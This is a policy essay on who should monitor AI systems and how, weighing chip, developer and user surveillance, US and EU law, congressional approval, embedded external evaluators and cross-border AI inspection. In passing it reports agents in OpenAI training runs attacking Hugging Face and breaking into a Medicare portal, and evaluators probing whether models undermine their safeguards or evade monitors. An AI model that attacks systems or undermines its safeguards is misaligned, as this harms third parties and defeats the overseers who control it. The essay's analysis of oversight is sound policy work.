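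The claim about checks is also plausible, because surveillance used to require many people. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989, roughly one for every 180 inhabitants, and still relied on informants. With AI, a government could read everything with a small fraction of those staff.

Those people could also refuse, as soldiers sometimes do in a coup, whereas an AI system built to obey would not. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* gives the example of a system that combines camera footage, purchased data, mortgage applications and other lawfully collected information to identify possible crimes and obtain warrants. A malicious government could use the system to prosecute opponents while ignoring its allies' offences. The charges might well be true, so defendants would struggle to prove that the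 government had singled them out.

But the objection does not apply equally to every monitor, because some don't need to read what people ask.

### Watching chips, developers or users

An authority that watches chips sees registers, locations and electricity use. One that watches developers also sees records of training runs, safety tests and the companies' own agents. One that watches every user sees customers' requests and what the AI did in response. The table shows what each authority would learn about three different people or organisations.

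| | Watching chips | Watching developers | Watching every user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journalist with a leaked document | Nothing | Nothing, unless an incident file includes her chats | The document, her questions and clues to her source |
| Security researcher testing a client's network | Nothing, unless she rents a large cluster | How the company vets people like her | Work that looks like an attack, and flaws nobody has repaired |
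| Hostile foreign agency | A huge training run, but not a stolen model on thirty chips | Perhaps an attempt to steal weights | Its requests to a company's model, but nothing it does with its own copy |

Watching every user would harm a journalist even if no official ever opened her file, because her source could not be sure of that and might stop talking to her. A security researcher would risk a false accusation, and would also reveal unfixed security flaws to the government, whose spies might prefer to exploit them rather than have them fixed.

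The foreign agency has the least to fear from the monitors, since it can run downloaded model weights on its own computers. It might benefit, because a central archive of everyone's AI use would be an excellent target for its hackers. In 2024 Chinese hackers broke into American telephone companies and copied some of the information that law enforcement had requested under court orders.

Watching developers seems to offer the best trade-off of the three options. The agents that attacked Hugging Face and broke into the Medicare portal were in OpenAI's own tests and training runs, so an authority could have looked for both incidents without reading any customer's chats. Watching developers would not catch a criminal who used a commercial agent to attack a hospital. To detect that, a provider could search its own logs for specific conduct, such as an agent running an exploit against a stranger's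 server, and leave ordinary conversations alone.

Even a very accurate monitor would expose many innocent people if it watched every user. At the earlier calculation's rate of one false alarm per million sessions, officials would read roughly 365,000 sessions a year from innocent people.

### What American and European law would allow

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and police usually need a warrant from a judge to search someone's private papers. But in 1976 the Supreme Court ruled that this protection doesn't cover records held by a person's bank. In Carpenter v. United States (2018), the Court declined to extend this exception to a week of phone location data, partly because such data reveals so much about a person's life. Chats with an AI model seem at least as revealing, so a law that sent all of them to the government would probably fail in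 court, though a chip register would face much less difficulty.

Inspections of developers fall in between. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that police could not demand hotels' guest registers on the spot without first giving the hotels a chance to object to a neutral decision-maker. The Court gives inspectors more leeway with a few closely regulated businesses, such as mines and gun dealers, and Congress could try to add frontier AI to that group. Foreigners abroad have little protection under the Fourth Amendment, which makes it easier to monitor both the hostile agency and a Canadian hospital that uses an American model.

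European law is stricter about mass collection. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that made telecom companies keep records of everyone's calls and locations. In 2020 it ruled that governments may run automated analysis on all users' data only when they face a serious threat to national security that is real and present or foreseeable. A court or independent body must be able to review the decision, and a person must recheck any match before officials act against someone. Those rulings concerned data about who contacted whom and from where, so a permanent monitor that read the content of everyone's chats would be much harder to defend.

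Data protection law requires European authorities to have a legal basis for using personal data and forbids them to keep it longer than necessary. For inspections of developers, trade secrets matter more than personal data. American officials who unlawfully disclose a company's secrets commit a crime, and the EU's AI Act requires authorities to keep such information confidential. The threat of punishment may deter leaks, but punishment cannot undo a leak once a rival has learned a training method.

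### Testing the remedies

Warrants work best once there is a suspect. A judge could let an official open one customer's log after the monitor had linked that customer to attacks on twelve hospitals. But a judge cannot issue a warrant against someone nobody suspects yet, so the search that first identifies a suspect has to run without one. That search would be less intrusive if it ran on the provider's computers and the customer's name stayed hidden until a judge approved its release.

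A law could also limit the monitor to a short list of conduct, such as breaking into computers or making biological weapons. There would be pressure to expand the list after every shocking crime that the records might have solved. Deleting unflagged records after a few days would help prevent officials from misusing them, but the monitor would then lack the weeks of history it needs to catch slow attacks.

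Courts could require a tamper-proof log of every search that officials make. American experience with such logs is mixed. According to a foreign intelligence surveillance court ruling released in 2023 by the government, FBI staff had improperly searched intercepted communications for information about arrested protesters and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Justice Department reviewers could find these searches because the FBI had logged them, but only after they had happened.

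Separating detection from enforcement would prevent the people who make arrests from browsing the records, and would give the people who read the records no power of arrest. IAEA inspectors already work under a similar division. The separation offers little protection if one president can dismiss the heads of both bodies.

Two rival agencies reading the same chats would catch more attacks than one, but twice as many officials would have access to the chats. It would be safer for the second agency to check the first one's searches without reading users' records.

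### Requiring Congress to approve

Requiring legislative approval could stop a dangerous system before it starts operating. Under the Institute for Law & AI proposal, Congress would list "Protected Use Cases" and ban AI in them by default. The candidates include criminal investigations and domestic intelligence-gathering, so the ban could easily cover a government AI monitor.

To use AI for one of these purposes, the president would send Congress a description of the system, its safeguards, its test results, and who may use it for what. After negotiating with the president, Congress would pass an ordinary law permitting only that system. The law could expire after a set time, require regular reports, or cancel the approval if the executive broke any condition. Federal employees who deliberately ignored the ban, and companies that deliberately helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties.

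This proposal builds on the idea of agents that refuse unlawful orders. Even a law-abiding agent may exploit gaps in the law, and legislators can more easily judge a particular system than foresee every gap, much as senators question a nominee without first fully defining good character.

The obvious objection is that Congress is gridlocked and knows little about AI. In response, the proposal calls for a new Congressional AI Research Office, with separate staff for the majority and minority parties, so that members need not rely on the executive branch's experts. The office would help with expertise but not with gridlock. A blocked vote would stop a useful monitor from operating as well as an abusive one, and a president whose party controlled Congress might get either approved.

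The proposal also has a loophole, because it would approve "narrow" AI systems in advance on the grounds that they seem unlikely to replace many civil servants. A narrow classifier that only flagged certain political phrases in everyone's chats could still be extremely intrusive. For monitors, Congress would do better to base the exemption on what a system reads than on how general its abilities are.

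### Outside evaluators and the White House accord

Alternatively, people from outside the companies could do the monitoring. In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Later that month, their companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI.

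The one-page AI Responsibility Accord has four layers. Each company monitors its models during training and use, has an internal team check those controls, hires an outside auditor or evaluator, and has an independent board committee make sure problems get fixed. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that President Trump called this "self-policing". The accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. The companies will meet to set the standards themselves.

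Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic promises access comparable to an employee's, including conversations with staff and a view of models during training. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, or about $200 million a year. OpenAI's search through old records would cost slightly less than that if it continued at its daily rate for a year.

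OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November:

- **Apollo Research** is sending six people for four months to find out whether models try to undermine their own safeguards.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training that rewards successful behaviour, and also plans to test the company's monitors.
- **Transluce** will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour.
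- **Goodfire** will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

One argument for embedded evaluators is that they can observe a model during development, when the trouble started. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. The same argument applies to the American government's voluntary review, which takes place shortly before release. Embedded evaluators can also start work without a new law, and they have no police powers to abuse. People who think the recent incidents were ordinary engineering failures, as the AI researcher Yann LeCun does, have less reason to want anything stronger than embedded evaluators.

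The argument against relying on these evaluators is that the companies decide how much they see. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo can talk freely only with OpenAI employees the company has approved, and that none of the four assessors can read the staff's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet and that assessors may ask to speak to other employees.

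The terms for publication are better than critics sometimes suggest. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo as saying that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence but not a finding that is merely unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise, which seems right.

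Earlier negotiations show how much depends on the companies' goodwill. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, cites two people who said Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic says this does not describe all its discussions and that evaluators it has worked with before control what they publish, but it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI says it seeks only to remove confidential information.

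METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the Hugging Face attack together, stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they received a fuller set of transcripts only on their third visit, after pointing out gaps. They also said that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they wrote and edited their report. An inspector with a legal right of entry would not have that worry, because the inspector would not need an invitation.

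Evaluators can also depend on AI companies for money. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, although it says that funding should eventually come from "pooled or government sources", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. The two companies have also run a joint business group since December 2025, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports. In a public letter, AI researchers say that evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they evaluate. METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser, question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

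Accounting has already faced the problem of companies choosing and paying their own inspectors. In 2000 the auditor Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million from other work for it. After Enron collapsed in a fraud scandal, Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and created an oversight board funded by a levy. An AI regulator could collect a similar levy from developers and assign evaluators itself, so that no developer chose or directly paid its own evaluator.

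Even a fully independent evaluator may lack the power to stop anything. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* that ethics review of military AI achieves little without formal power to halt a project. Their mathematical model doesn't prove this, because it assumes a veto is fully enforceable, and their nuclear precedent is weak, because IAEA inspectors can't halt anything themselves. The practical point still applies to embedded evaluators, since a company can read a damning report and carry on.

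In October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called voluntary commitments insufficient. They proposed a body that would set containment standards for the whole industry and publicly report serious incidents, according to Infostart's *Tudósok százai így tennének pórázt az AI-ra* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, replied that the AI Act can already handle the risks. The Act lets the European Commission demand documents from developers and, in some cases, test a model itself. These powers are a stronger basis for monitoring developers than anything in the accord, and they don't require the Commission to read every user's chats.

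### Letting another country's AI inspect

A government that distrusts its own AI monitor will trust a foreign one even less. It might still accept one in exchange for access to chips or the right to inspect its rival, or to clear itself of a false accusation before the rival responded with sabotage. An AI inspector could copy far more of the host's information than a human visitor could remember. The inspecting country would also risk having the host steal the inspector's weights.

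The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a similar problem in the Trilateral Initiative from 1996 to 2002. They wanted inspectors to confirm that a sealed container held weapons plutonium without learning the weapon's design. They developed an "information barrier", a detector that takes detailed measurements inside a closed system and shows the inspectors only whether the container passed or failed. They never put it into regular use.

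An AI monitor could run inside the host's data centre on a computer with no outside connection. It would read the logs and answer one agreed question, such as whether any training run had exceeded 10²⁶ operations. If it gave one yes-or-no answer a day, it would need more than 40 billion years to smuggle out a two-terabyte file of weights. A shorter secret, such as the size of a new model, could still leak within weeks, so the two countries would have to agree on the questions in advance.

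The United States and China would find it harder to agree on who builds the monitor. If American engineers trained it, Chinese officials would suspect that it overlooked American violations. Sharing the weights would not reassure them, because nobody can interpret weights well enough to rule out a hidden flaw. The two countries could count chips and operations with a simple program that both could read line by line. For tasks that required AI, each could use its own model to check the same sealed logs, and human inspectors would investigate if either model raised an alarm.

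This arrangement would produce more false alarms, and each country would have an incentive to make its own model oversensitive to get inspectors into the other's sites. A yearly limit on inspections would discourage that, but the two governments would have to bargain over the number, as Khrushchev and the Americans did in 1963. The host would still control the logs, so both models could miss a training run it never recorded.
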